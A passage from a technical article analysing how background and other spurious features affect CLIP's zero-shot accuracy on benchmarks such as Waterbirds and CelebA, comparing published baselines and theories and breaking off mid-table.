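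The zero-shot averages in the same table, including the 92.2% for ResNet-50, presumably use the same weights. If 92.2% were a test average, the model would have to label 99% of the images outside the worst group correctly, which is hard to believe when it gets most of the worst group wrong. The weighting probably accounts for a good part of the gap between 92% on average and 37% in the worst group.

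The same check works on other papers:

- ***SAGE*** reports 92.7% on average and 23.5% in the worst group for ViT-B/32 with 80 templates. A test average could not exceed 91.5%, so the weights must differ from the test proportions.
- **Setlur and colleagues** describe their figure as average performance across groups, which sounds like a group mean. But their zero-shot model has an average of 91.97% with a worst group of 59.38%, and a group mean could not exceed 89.8%. Their linear classifier, with 98.75% and 70.71%, rules out a test average as well. Training weights fit both results.
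- **Hasanebrahimi and colleagues** report 83.72% and 31.93% for ViT-L/14, which rules out a group mean by less than a point. Their averages are mostly well below those in other papers for the same architectures, as one would expect from a test average, but the figures don't prove it.

The choice hardly matters on CelebA, because blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and the test images, and the shares of the other three groups differ by at most five percentage points between the two sets.

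### The same architecture in different papers

Later papers usually start by measuring plain zero-shot CLIP, so that they have a baseline for their own method. These baselines should agree if the checkpoint, the prompts and the test images are the same. The setups were as follows:

| Source | Waterbirds prompts | CelebA prompts | Average on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | "This is a picture of a ..." | "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair." | Training-weighted |
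| *SAGE*, fixed prompt | "an image of ..." | "person with dark hair", "person with blond hair" | Training-weighted |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Pattern such as "a photo of a ..." | Same pattern | Probably test average |
| Setlur and colleagues | "This is the image of a ..." | Standard prompts | Training-weighted |

*SAGE* includes two further baselines. One averages the similarities over 80 general-purpose templates, including "a sketch of a ..." and "a photo of a dirty ...". The other uses a single random template, and its reported result is the mean of three draws.

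On Waterbirds the results were (worst group / average, in percent):

| Source | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 25.7 / 87.3 | 47.0 / 88.8 | 36.6 / 92.2 |
| *SAGE*, fixed prompt | 27.6 / 88.6 | 27.5 / 80.4 | 41.0 / 88.7 |
| *SAGE*, 80 templates | 33.3 / 93.2 | 23.5 / 92.7 | 48.4 / 92.7 |
| *SAGE*, random template | 39.6 / 92.1 | 34.2 / 91.4 | 45.8 / 87.3 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9 / 83.7 | 41.4 / 68.5 | 35.4 / 80.6 |
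| Setlur and colleagues | 59.4 / 92.0 | – | – |

On CelebA they were:

| Source | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 62.1 / 71.9 | – | 74.0 / 81.9 |
| *SAGE*, fixed prompt | 74.0 / 80.5 | 68.9 / 78.3 | 75.2 / 81.6 |
| *SAGE*, 80 templates | 75.5 / 82.0 | 67.6 / 77.8 | 70.5 / 79.1 |
| *SAGE*, random template | 80.4 / 82.8 | 69.1 / 76.0 | 68.1 / 75.3 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 73.4 / 81.2 | 78.9 / 84.3 | 69.7 / 81.6 |
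| Setlur and colleagues | 77.7 / 81.1 | – | – |

Published figures for the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds range from 25.7% to 59.4%, a spread of 34 points. On CelebA the spread is 18 points, or 7 without Zhang and Ré's figure. Sampling error cannot explain the spread on Waterbirds, because the papers use the same test images.

Worst-group accuracy involves no weights, so the kind of average can't explain differences in it. It does explain some of the differences in the second number of each pair, the average accuracy. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report a much higher worst-group accuracy than *SAGE* does with its fixed prompt, but an average 12 points lower. The most likely reason is that the two averages weight the groups differently.

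Differences in prompts explain much of the variation between published scores. In *SAGE*, the score of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds rises from 27.6% with the fixed prompt to 33.3% with 80 templates and 39.6% with random ones. The class names stay the same, so the template alone can change the score by 12 points. The effect also depends on the model. Averaging 80 templates raised the scores of ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 but lowered the score of ViT-B/32.

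Zhang and Ré's work contains a similar discrepancy. For zero-shot ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the main table lists a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% and an average of 92.2%, while an appendix table lists 49.8% and 91.0%. The higher worst-group figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because the main table lists the appendix's pair of numbers for a method that mixes the linear probe with the zero-shot classifier. Zhang and Ré tried mixing weights from 0 to 1, and a weight of 0 leaves the zero-shot classifier unchanged. Both figures are therefore probably real zero-shot scores, perhaps with different templates. The choice of baseline matters because a method that reaches 50% gains about 13 points over the lower figure and almost nothing over the higher one.

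Scores agree closely when the prompts do. *SAGE* took its fixed prompts from an earlier paper on a repair method called ROBOSHOT, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues copied that paper's baselines for two other image-text models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. This gives two separate measurements with the same prompts:

| Model and benchmark | *SAGE* | Figures in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGN, Waterbirds | 50.0 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 72.0 |
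| AltCLIP, Waterbirds | 37.2 / 90.3 | 35.8 / 90.1 |
| ALIGN, CelebA | 78.2 / 82.4 | 77.2 / 81.8 |
| AltCLIP, CelebA | 80.2 / 82.9 | 79.7 / 82.3 |

The worst-group figures differ by at most 1.4 points, so differences in software and image processing seem to matter little. Larger disagreements more likely come from the prompts or the checkpoint.

The checkpoint is the more likely explanation for the 59.4% reported by Setlur and colleagues. Their prompt, "This is the image of a waterbird", is almost the same as Zhang and Ré's "This is a picture of a waterbird", yet their score is more than twice as high. They cite both OpenAI's models and the DataComp project, which trained CLIP models on other data, and they call the model ViT-L/14 in one place and ViT-L/16 in another. If the weights were not OpenAI's, a large difference would not be surprising. Peng and colleagues' ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B,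 scored 52.5% with 80 prompts per class, compared with 33.3% for the ViT-L/14 in *SAGE* with 80 templates.

Without this row, the Waterbirds scores for ViT-L/14 range from 25.7% to 39.6%, about the range that *SAGE* produced by changing templates. This range more realistically shows how much the baseline varies for one checkpoint.

The dataset version probably explains little. *SAGE* and Peng and colleagues both give the standard total of 5,794 test images, and Zhang and Ré kept the splits of earlier work. On CelebA, Setlur and colleagues describe the task the other way round from everyone else, with gender as the class and hair colour as the spurious attribute. Their results suggest that this description is a mistake. Their model predicted the class with 81.1% accuracy, which is close to the usual figure for hair colour, and the supposed spurious attribute with 99.2% accuracy, which is plausible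 for gender but would be remarkable for hair colour.

### Which group is worst

The worst Waterbirds group changes between Peng and colleagues' models, and chance does not explain the change. In every model, the two lowest group accuracies differ by at least 12 points, and the standard error of that difference is under 3 points.

When a paper reports only the minimum accuracy, the digits often narrow down which group it belongs to, because the accuracy in a group of $n$ images must be a whole number divided by $n$. For example, Setlur and colleagues report 59.38%. This is impossible in a group of 642 waterbirds, where 381 correct predictions give 59.35% and 382 give 59.50%. In a group of 2,255 landbirds, 1,339 correct predictions give 59.38%. The worst group must therefore be one of the two landbird groups, almost certainly landbirds on water.

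The table applies this test to the zero-shot baselines. It assumes the standard test sets and ordinary rounding.

| Source and model | Worst-group accuracy | Groups that fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 41.37% | Landbirds only |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 35.36% | Waterbirds only |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 31.93% | Either |
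| *SAGE*, fixed prompt, ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | Landbirds only |
| Setlur and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 59.38% | Landbirds only |
| **CelebA** | | |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | Blond men (142 of 180) or a non-blond group |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | Any except blond men |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 69.69% | Non-blond men or women |
| Setlur and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 77.69% | Non-blond men or women |
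| Zhang and Ré, ResNet-50 | 74.0% | Any except blond men |
| Zhang and Ré, ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | Any except blond men |
| *SAGE*, fixed prompt, ViT-B/32 | 68.9% | Any, including blond men (124 of 180) |
| *SAGE*, fixed prompt, ResNet-50 | 75.2% | Any except blond men |
| *SAGE*, fixed prompt, ViT-L/14 | 74.0% | Any except blond men |

On Waterbirds, the worst group can depend on the model. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' paper, ViT-B/32 does worst on landbirds and ResNet-50 does worst on waterbirds. ViT-B/32 also does worst on landbirds in *SAGE* and in Peng and colleagues' results, even though the prompts differ and Peng and colleagues' model was trained on different data.

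The CelebA result is more surprising because blond men, the group this benchmark is known for, cannot be the worst group in most of these baselines. The reported accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers on the 180 images of blond men only for ViT-B/32, in both papers that tested it. The match for Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' figure is probably not a coincidence, since only about one in 50 percentages with two decimals would match. So the worst group in CelebA seems to vary, with blond men worst in some baselines and non-blond people worst in others. In the latter cases, the reported digits are not enough to tell whether the worst group is non-blond men or non-blond women.

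The averages support the same conclusion. Non-blond people make up 87% of the CelebA test set. Zhang and Ré's zero-shot ResNet-50 averages 81.9% with no group below 74.0%, so its accuracy on non-blond people must be between 79% and 83%. It therefore labels about one in five of them as blond. By contrast, the linear probe on the same embeddings averages 94.7% but has a worst-group accuracy of 11.9%. Its worst group must be blond men, because every other group is large enough that such low accuracy would pull the average below 94.7%.

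A low zero-shot score on CelebA often has a different cause than a low score from a supervised classifier. The model labels too many non-blond people as blond, and the wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. The score is also more precise if the worst group is the 7,535 non-blond men rather than the 180 blond men. An accuracy of 74% on the non-blond men has a standard error of only 0.5 points.

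## Why the background enters the score

The two similarities that CLIP compares use the same image embedding, so the comparison reduces to one product:

$$s = v \cdot u_W - v \cdot u_L = v \cdot (u_W - u_L)$$

Here $v$ is the image embedding, and $u_W$ and $u_L$ are the embeddings of the waterbird and landbird prompts. CLIP outputs "waterbird" if the score $s$ is positive. The margin equals $s$ for a waterbird and $-s$ for a landbird.

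Subtracting one prompt embedding from the other cancels whatever they have in common and leaves a single direction, $d = u_W - u_L$, in a space of several hundred dimensions. Anything in the photograph that moves the image embedding along this direction changes the score, whether it is the bird's bill or the lake behind it. If a feature moves the embedding only at right angles to $d$, it has no effect, however well CLIP recognises it. The direction may represent more than birds, since the two class names also differ in the words "water" and "land".

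### Four parts of the score

Peng and colleagues split the image embedding into a part for the object, a part for the background, an interaction between the two, and a remainder that is specific to the photograph. Multiplying each part by $d$ splits the score in the same way:

$$s = \text{offset} + \text{object} + \text{background} + \text{interaction} + \text{remainder}$$

The offset is the average score over all images. Peng and colleagues' formulas have no offset because they first subtract the average embedding, which an ordinary zero-shot classifier does not do. The object part is the average score for one kind of bird minus the offset, and the background part is the average score for one kind of background minus the offset. The interaction is what a particular combination of bird and background adds to the other three parts.

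The next table applies this to the mallard from the first section and to a woodpecker, a landbird. All numbers are invented, and the remainder is zero.

| Image | Offset | Object | Background | Interaction | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a lake | −0.005 | +0.010 | +0.028 | −0.003 | +0.030 | Waterbird |
| Mallard in bamboo | −0.005 | +0.010 | −0.028 | +0.003 | −0.020 | **Landbird** |
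| Woodpecker in bamboo | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.028 | −0.003 | −0.046 | Landbird |
| Woodpecker on a lake | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.028 | +0.003 | +0.016 | **Waterbird** |

The object part has the right sign in every row, so the model recognises the birds. But the background part is almost three times as large, so the model gives both birds the wrong label (in bold) on the unusual background.

The embedding splits cleanly into an object part and a background part only if objects and backgrounds are independent. Most photographs of ducks on the web show water, so the average embedding of a duck partly represents water, and the object part overlaps with the background part. Peng and colleagues overlook this in their proof that the parts are at right angles, because they replace the average background of one object with the average background of all images. The Waterbirds test set avoids the problem,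 since half of each class is on each background.

Their group accuracies therefore give a rough idea of how large the parts are in real models. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. An accuracy of 88.5% for landbirds on land then means that their average score is 1.2 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Converting all four accuracies in this way and averaging gives the following values, in standard deviations:

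| Model | Offset | Object | Background | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | +0.25 | ±0.65 | ±0.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.24 | ±0.79 | ±0.60 | −0.07 |
| ViT-L/14 | +0.06 | ±0.93 | ±0.62 | −0.18 |
| ViT-H/14 | −0.52 | ±0.66 | ±0.48 | −0.12 |

A positive offset favours "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". The interaction column gives the value for waterbirds on water.

The background outweighs the bird only in ViT-B/32. In the other three models it is about two thirds to three quarters as strong as the bird. ViT-H/14 has the weakest background part, yet its worst-group accuracy is only 41%, mainly because its offset strongly favours "landbird". The best possible offset would raise that to about 57%. For ViT-B/32, the best offset would raise worst-group accuracy from 35% to only about 47%, because no offset can help both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

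### How training links the sea to the pelican

In each training step, the embedding of an image moves in the direction

$$u_{\text{true}} - \sum_j p_j\, u_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to caption $j$. Now take all the photographs that show the sea. Early in training the probabilities are nearly equal, so the sum is close to the average caption. Whatever the sea photographs have in common therefore moves towards their average caption and away from the average caption of all photographs.

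Suppose 0.8% of the captions of sea photographs mention a pelican, compared with 0.1% of all captions. Training then moves CLIP's representation of the sea towards its representation of the word "pelican". This effect weakens as the model's probabilities come to match the captions. The association helps CLIP match photographs to captions, the task it is trained on, because sea photographs are more likely to have captions about pelicans. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same similarity to identify a bird.

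Peng and colleagues derive this pull from CLIP's loss and relate its strength to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, z) = \log \frac{p(x, z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

In the pelican example, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is about 2.1. The derivation assumes that captions name both the object and the setting, but many real captions name only the object. With such captions, the sea may raise the pelican score even more, because there is no word "sea" for it to match.

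If this account is right, accuracy should depend on how often things appear together in the training captions. Qu and Xie (2025) tested this on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in the LAION-400M captions and generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second thing. Zero-shot accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97.

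An image generator may draw unusual pairs less well, which would also lower accuracy. Qu and Xie reduced this problem in a second experiment by pasting a small picture of another object into real ImageNet photographs, at no more than 10% of the photograph's size. Accuracy still differed by 10 points between high and low PMI, with a correlation of 0.75. Both experiments vary a second object and not the whole background, but the argument about training applies to anything visible in the photograph.

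Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occur together in its training data, and could predict its performance from how often each object occurs on its own. They conclude that CLIP learns to separate objects and recombine them. The two findings are compatible if CLIP separates objects well but incompletely. When two prompts' similarities to an image differ by a few hundredths, a weak link between the sea and "pelican" is enough to change the label.

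### Setlur and colleagues' simplified model

Setlur and colleagues prove that contrastive training can produce a classifier that is worse than random guessing on images where class and background conflict. Their proof uses a much simpler world than the web:

- **Images.** The class $y$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background $c$ is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the class with a probability $p$ above 50%. An image contains a bird signal $x_r$, which is $y$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and a background signal $x_c$, which is exactly $c$. It also contains noise unrelated to either.
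- **Captions.** There are only four captions, two for the classes and two for the backgrounds. No caption mentions both.
- **Encoders.** Both encoders are linear, and each embedding has two useful numbers. The loss is a simplified form of the contrastive loss.
- **Test.** The correlation between class and background is the same in pretraining and in the task.

In this solution, the text encoder gives "waterbird" and "water background" the same embedding because the two captions go with almost the same images. The bird and background classifiers are therefore the same function. The image encoder relies more on the background signal when the bird signal is noisy. On a waterbird in a forest, the function cannot classify both the bird and the background correctly, and it usually gets the background right. If the bird signal is noisy enough, bird accuracy falls below 50% on images where the bird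 and background conflict, while the background classifier makes few errors in any group.

More data does not help in this model because the result already assumes unlimited data. The loss is lowest when the encoders rely on the background, so adding images with the same correlation and kind of captions leaves the solution unchanged. Images with a weaker correlation or more detailed captions could change it.

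The identical text embeddings are a questionable step. Setlur and colleagues solve for the text encoder separately, and one of its two numbers is the same for all four captions. Minimising their loss over both linear encoders together gives two different classifiers instead. With $\rho = 2p - 1$, they are

$$\text{class: } (1-\rho^2)\,x_r + \rho\,\sigma_r^2\,x_c \qquad\qquad \text{background: } x_c$$

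If $\sigma_r = 1$ and the background matches in 95% of the images, the class score weights the bird by 0.19 and the background by 0.90. Classifying by this score mislabels almost every waterbird on land, while the background classifier is always right. The main result therefore holds without identical text embeddings, but only when the bird and background are strongly correlated. With $\sigma_r = 1$, accuracy on the conflicting images falls below 50% only if the background matches in more than about 81% of the training images.

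### Recognising the background in real CLIP

Setlur and colleagues also measured how well a real CLIP model recognises the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds, they used the prompts "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest".

| What the model predicts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.38% | 91.97% | 77.69% | 81.11% |
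| Spurious attribute | 90.55% | 96.33% | 95.01% | 99.15% |

As in the simplified model, the attribute is much easier to recognise than the class. But the text embeddings in real CLIP are not identical. If they were, CLIP would classify each image in a conflicting group correctly for one label and wrongly for the other, so the two accuracies would add up to 100%. On Waterbirds they add up to at least 150%. The class accuracy is also above 50% in every group, although other CLIP models fall below that.

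A model can recognise the background without relying on it to classify birds. A model that could perfectly tell forests from lakes would still classify birds correctly if the scenery did not affect the difference between its bird prompts' scores. You and colleagues plotted the embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions and found that they separate by background more clearly than by bird. This shows that the background is a prominent part of the image embedding, but its effect on the label also depends on the prompts.

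### How well the assumptions fit

Several of the model's assumptions exaggerate how useful the background is on web data. The model's background signal has no noise, whereas real backgrounds vary. Real captions also describe far more than a class or a setting. Nobody knows the true value of $p$ for OpenAI's CLIP, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

The assumption about captions matters a great deal. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed images with a similar correlation and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their example of cows on grass, the cows vary a lot in appearance while the grass looks much the same everywhere. A model trained with supervised learning learns to rely on the grass, but one trained with contrastive learning learns to rely on the cow, provided that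 the captions describe how the cows vary.

In their analysis, the similarity between an image and a text is a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each weight is the covariance, in the training data, between an image feature and a caption feature. The background can therefore raise the score, because grass in the image covaries positively with "cow" in the caption. But the weight of the cow itself grows with the amount of variation that the captions describe.

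With the earlier numbers, a standard deviation of 1 for the object and a background that matches in 95% of the images, their formula gives the object a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 0.9. Accuracy on the conflicting images is then about 71%, assuming very little noise in the background signal. If the captions contain only the class, the object's weight falls to 1 and accuracy drops to about 54%. Setlur and colleagues' loss gives almost 0% accuracy on similar data, partly because it reduces the weight of noisy signals.

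Neither theory can predict the score of a particular CLIP model, because small changes in the assumptions shift the predicted result from almost complete failure to moderate success. In both, a correlation in the training data gives the background some weight. Wang and colleagues also conclude from their theory that the CLIP objective adds no robustness, but they report that larger models and better training data reduce the problem. So the claim that more data doesn't help shouldn't be applied to all data.

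### Is the image embedding or the text embedding at fault?

The background part of the score is a dot product of two vectors, so it is nonzero only if the image embedding encodes the background and the difference between the prompt embeddings has a component in that direction. Some uses, such as searching for pictures of beaches, require the image embedding to encode the background, so this is not a defect in itself.

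In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) first checked that the background changes the predictions. They erased the background from the Waterbirds images and classified the birds again with three CLIP models. Accuracy rose for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, fell for waterbirds on water, and changed little for landbirds on land.

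Removing the background gives better evidence than a difference between groups. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that a drop in accuracy may come from confusing similar classes rather than from the background. This test leaves the bird unchanged, so confusion between species alone can't explain the resulting change. But a bird on a blank background is an unusual image, which may itself have some effect.

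Dai and Joshi then compared prompts with photographs that did not contain the object in the prompt. "A photo of a camel" was closer to deserts without camels than "a photo of a cow" was, while the cow prompt was closer to pastures without cows. The same pattern held for polar bears with glaciers and pandas with bamboo forests. They conclude that the setting contaminates the text embeddings. The result fits the account of training well, but similarity alone can't show whether the text embedding for "camel" encodes some desert features or the image embedding for the desert encodes some camel features.

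### Removing the background from the embedding

A third experiment by Dai and Joshi comes closer to separating the two. They took a vector $h$ that represents the background and removed that direction from the image embedding:

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot h}{h \cdot h}\, h$$

They then classified $v'$ with the usual prompts. In some runs $h$ was the embedding of a text, such as "a photo of forest", and in others it was the embedding of a photograph without a bird. They chose $h$ using the known background of each test image, except in the runs with a random scene. The experiment is therefore a diagnosis, not a method that a user could apply directly. The table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second.

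| Direction removed | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 / 90.4 | 36.1 / 92.9 |
| Text: land or waterbody | 17.5 / 86.3 | 26.6 / 92.1 |
| Text: ocean, lake, forest or bamboo forest | 46.6 / 89.4 | 44.2 / 93.1 |
| Photograph: any random scene | 42.7 / 90.6 | 48.3 / 90.7 |
| Photograph: another land or water scene | 54.8 / 87.0 | 66.8 / 86.4 |
| Photograph: another scene of the same specific type | 57.9 / 87.5 | 71.3 / 81.7 |
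| Photograph: the exact background | 55.5 / 87.6 | 75.2 / 87.7 |

Photographs worked better than texts, and the general words "land" and "waterbody" lowered the worst-group accuracy even further. The reported digits and averages show that the 17.5% is the accuracy for waterbirds on land, so removing "a photo of land" lowered their scores when it should have raised them. Because image-text similarities in CLIP are normally positive, this implies that "a photo of land" is closer to the waterbird prompt than to the landbird prompt in the embedding space, the opposite of what a person would expect.

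The comparison still overstates the advantage of photographs. Two image embeddings are usually much more similar than an image embedding and a text embedding, so removing a photograph takes away more of $v$. Some of what it takes away is common to all photographs, which changes the offset. Even removing a random scene raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points for the ViT and 12 for the ResNet. Choosing the right type of scene raised it by a further 15 and 23 points, respectively.

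The CelebA results need the same correction. Dai and Joshi used a trained linear classifier there, with photographs of bald celebrities as the "background" for hair colour. With the ViT, removing the background using a photograph of a bald person of the same gender raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 83.9%. Using a text that named the gender instead raised it to 68.3%, but a meaningless string of letters and digits raised it to 61.7%, so much of the gain from the text has nothing to do with gender.

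### What trained classifiers recover

If the image embedding had not preserved information about the bird, no classifier could recover it. Several research teams tested this by training only a final layer on CLIP's image features. The figures below are worst-group accuracies from methods that use the group labels to give the rare groups more weight.

| Source and model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
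| You and colleagues, ViT | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| You and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 82.2% |
| Dai and Joshi, ViT | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Dai and Joshi, ResNet | 80.4% | 89.8% |
| Setlur and colleagues, large ViT | 93.2% | 90.8% |

Dai and Joshi's ViT uses the same image encoder in both tests on Waterbirds, but scores 35.7% with prompts and 85.7% with the trained layer. The encoder's output therefore contains most of the information needed to separate the classes, in a form that a linear classifier can use. They also trained such classifiers for 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women. Worst-group accuracy was above 75% for more than 25 of these attributes.

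The score also depends on the model. *FairerCLIP* (2024), which proposes a method for removing bias from CLIP's predictions, found that ResNet-50 features contain less information about the target class than ViT-L/14 features. This is consistent with the lower ResNet scores on Waterbirds.

Part of the gain from training may be unrelated to the background, because a trained layer also learns how the benchmark defines its classes, including the mislabelled species and doubtful cases such as kingfishers. A text prompt conveys only the ordinary meaning of "waterbird". The 50-point gap between the prompts and the trained layer is therefore an upper estimate of the harm from a background component in the text direction.

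The evidence suggests that the direction between the prompts is a large part of the problem, since a better direction exists in the same space. The image encoder can also be changed, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes one way to do this in CLIP's ViT-L/14. GPT-5-mini rated 4,096 components of the last four layers by how strongly they relate to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set those rated at least 3 out of 5 to zero. This change affects every later use of the model, including tasks for which the background is relevant, while rewording the prompts changes only the classifier at hand.

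## Finding which attribute a prediction relies on

Low worst-group accuracy can come from reliance on the background, an offset that favours one class everywhere, or difficulty telling the birds apart. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the groups are known, their accuracies are enough for a first diagnosis.

### Background or threshold

It helps to convert each accuracy into the share of images that the model labels "waterbird". For waterbirds this is the accuracy itself, and for landbirds it is 100% minus the accuracy. Peng and colleagues' ViT-H/14 gives:

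| | On land | On water | Effect of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds labelled "waterbird" | 3.73% | 28.35% | +24.6 points |
| Waterbirds labelled "waterbird" | 41.28% | 68.85% | +27.6 points |

A water background makes the label "waterbird" 25 to 28 percentage points more likely for both kinds of bird. A badly placed threshold alone can't cause this, because the threshold is the same on both backgrounds. A background that simply hides the birds doesn't usually cause it either, because that would normally lower accuracy for both classes.

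Two of the four groups are waterbirds, so the four shares should average about 50% for a model without an offset. For ViT-H/14 they average 36%, which is consistent with the offset towards "landbird" found earlier.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, published the group accuracies of two OpenAI models. In the same form, they show two quite different failures:

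| Share labelled "waterbird" | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 55.1% | 9.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 53.1% | 25.0% |

ResNet-50 has almost no offset, but a water background raises the share of images it labels "waterbird" by 33 to 49 percentage points. ViT-L/14 rarely outputs "waterbird" and misses 44% of waterbirds even on water backgrounds.

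The direct test is to move the threshold. Instead of labelling an image "waterbird" when its score $s$ is positive, the evaluator uses $s + b > 0$ and picks the $b$ that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Whatever this repairs was an offset. Without the scores of individual images, the bell-curve conversion from the previous section gives a rough estimate:

| Model | Measured worst group | With the best threshold | With no background effect either |
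|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41% | 57% | 74% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 34% | 67% | 81% |

Moving the threshold would nearly double the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 but hardly help ResNet-50. The remaining errors in the last column come from the birds themselves, including any that are mislabeled.

Gaps in percentage points can mislead when an accuracy is close to 100%. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on the unusual background is 9 points lower for landbirds and 22 points lower for waterbirds, but the background shifts the landbirds' scores about twice as far (1.2 standard deviations against 0.6). Few landbird scores cross the threshold because they start far from it.

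### Two attributes at once

With two attributes, the evaluator changes one and keeps the other fixed. Peng and colleagues did this for UrbanCars:

| Model | Both match the car | Only background changed | Only object changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.6% | 36.4% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.0% | 37.2% | 70.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.4% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 84.0% | 34.4% | 68.4% |

Changing the background lowers accuracy by 43 to 50 points, while changing the second object lowers it by 4 to 16. When the background conflicts with the car, the models predict the background's class about two times out of three, even though the second object still matches the car.

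All these accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with 250 images per column. If so, the difference between two columns has a standard error of almost 4 points. The 4.4-point loss for ViT-B/32 could therefore be chance, but the 15.6-point loss for ViT-H/14 is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

The comparison doesn't show that backgrounds generally matter more than objects, because the background takes up far more of an UrbanCars image than the second object does. The columns also combine urban and country cars, so the evaluator can't see an offset towards one class without separating the two classes.

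Testing one attribute at a time can also miss a joint effect. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.03, and changing either of two attributes lowers it by 0.02. Either change alone leaves the predicted label correct, but both together make it wrong. A complete test therefore needs images with both attributes changed.

### Searching for objects that change accuracy

These comparisons require someone to have labelled the attribute. Yang and colleagues looked for unlabelled ones in ImageNet with an object detector, OWL-ViT, which finds objects from their names. They took the names from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and left out those that were ImageNet classes. For each class and each detected object $s$, they calculated the difference in accuracy between images with and without the object:

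$$\delta(s) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{images with } s) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{images without } s)$$

They ran the search on the training images, because the validation set has only 50 per class. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, they list these examples:

| Class | Object | Difference in accuracy | Common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | 62.1 points | Water bottle |
| Can opener | Can | 45.2 points | Letter opener |
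| Eraser | Hand | 18.5 points | Pencil case |
| Whistle | Ring | 15.2 points | Padlock |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | 8.4 points | Pencil case |

A search over a thousand classes and many objects will turn up some large differences by chance, so the top results need checking on new images. The pacifier result passes this check on the validation images, where accuracy was 30.8% without a baby and 69.2 points higher with one, which implies that the model recognised every pacifier photographed with a baby.

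A person still has to decide whether the object is a spurious clue. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model may do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, but yellow is a reasonable clue to a taxi. Photographs with and without the object may also differ in other ways. A pacifier without a baby may be a product photograph, taken closer up and against a plain background, and the search can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the missing baby. The search also covers only things that a detector can find, which excludes lighting and image style.

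Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their results because CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men. This agrees with the earlier finding that blond men are not the worst group in most zero-shot baselines.

### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from the errors and need no list of objects. For each class, a captioning model describes the misclassified images, and a keyword extractor picks out the common words. Many of these words, such as "bird", will describe the correctly classified images just as well. To filter them out, Kim and colleagues score each keyword $a$ with CLIP:

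$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \mathrm{sim}(x, a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \mathrm{sim}(x, a)$$

Here $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the misclassified and correctly classified images of one class. If "bamboo" has an average similarity of 0.22 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.19 to the correctly classified ones (invented numbers), its score is 0.03. The published scores are evidently multiplied by 100, so this one would appear as 3.

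| Class | Keywords and scores |
|---|---|
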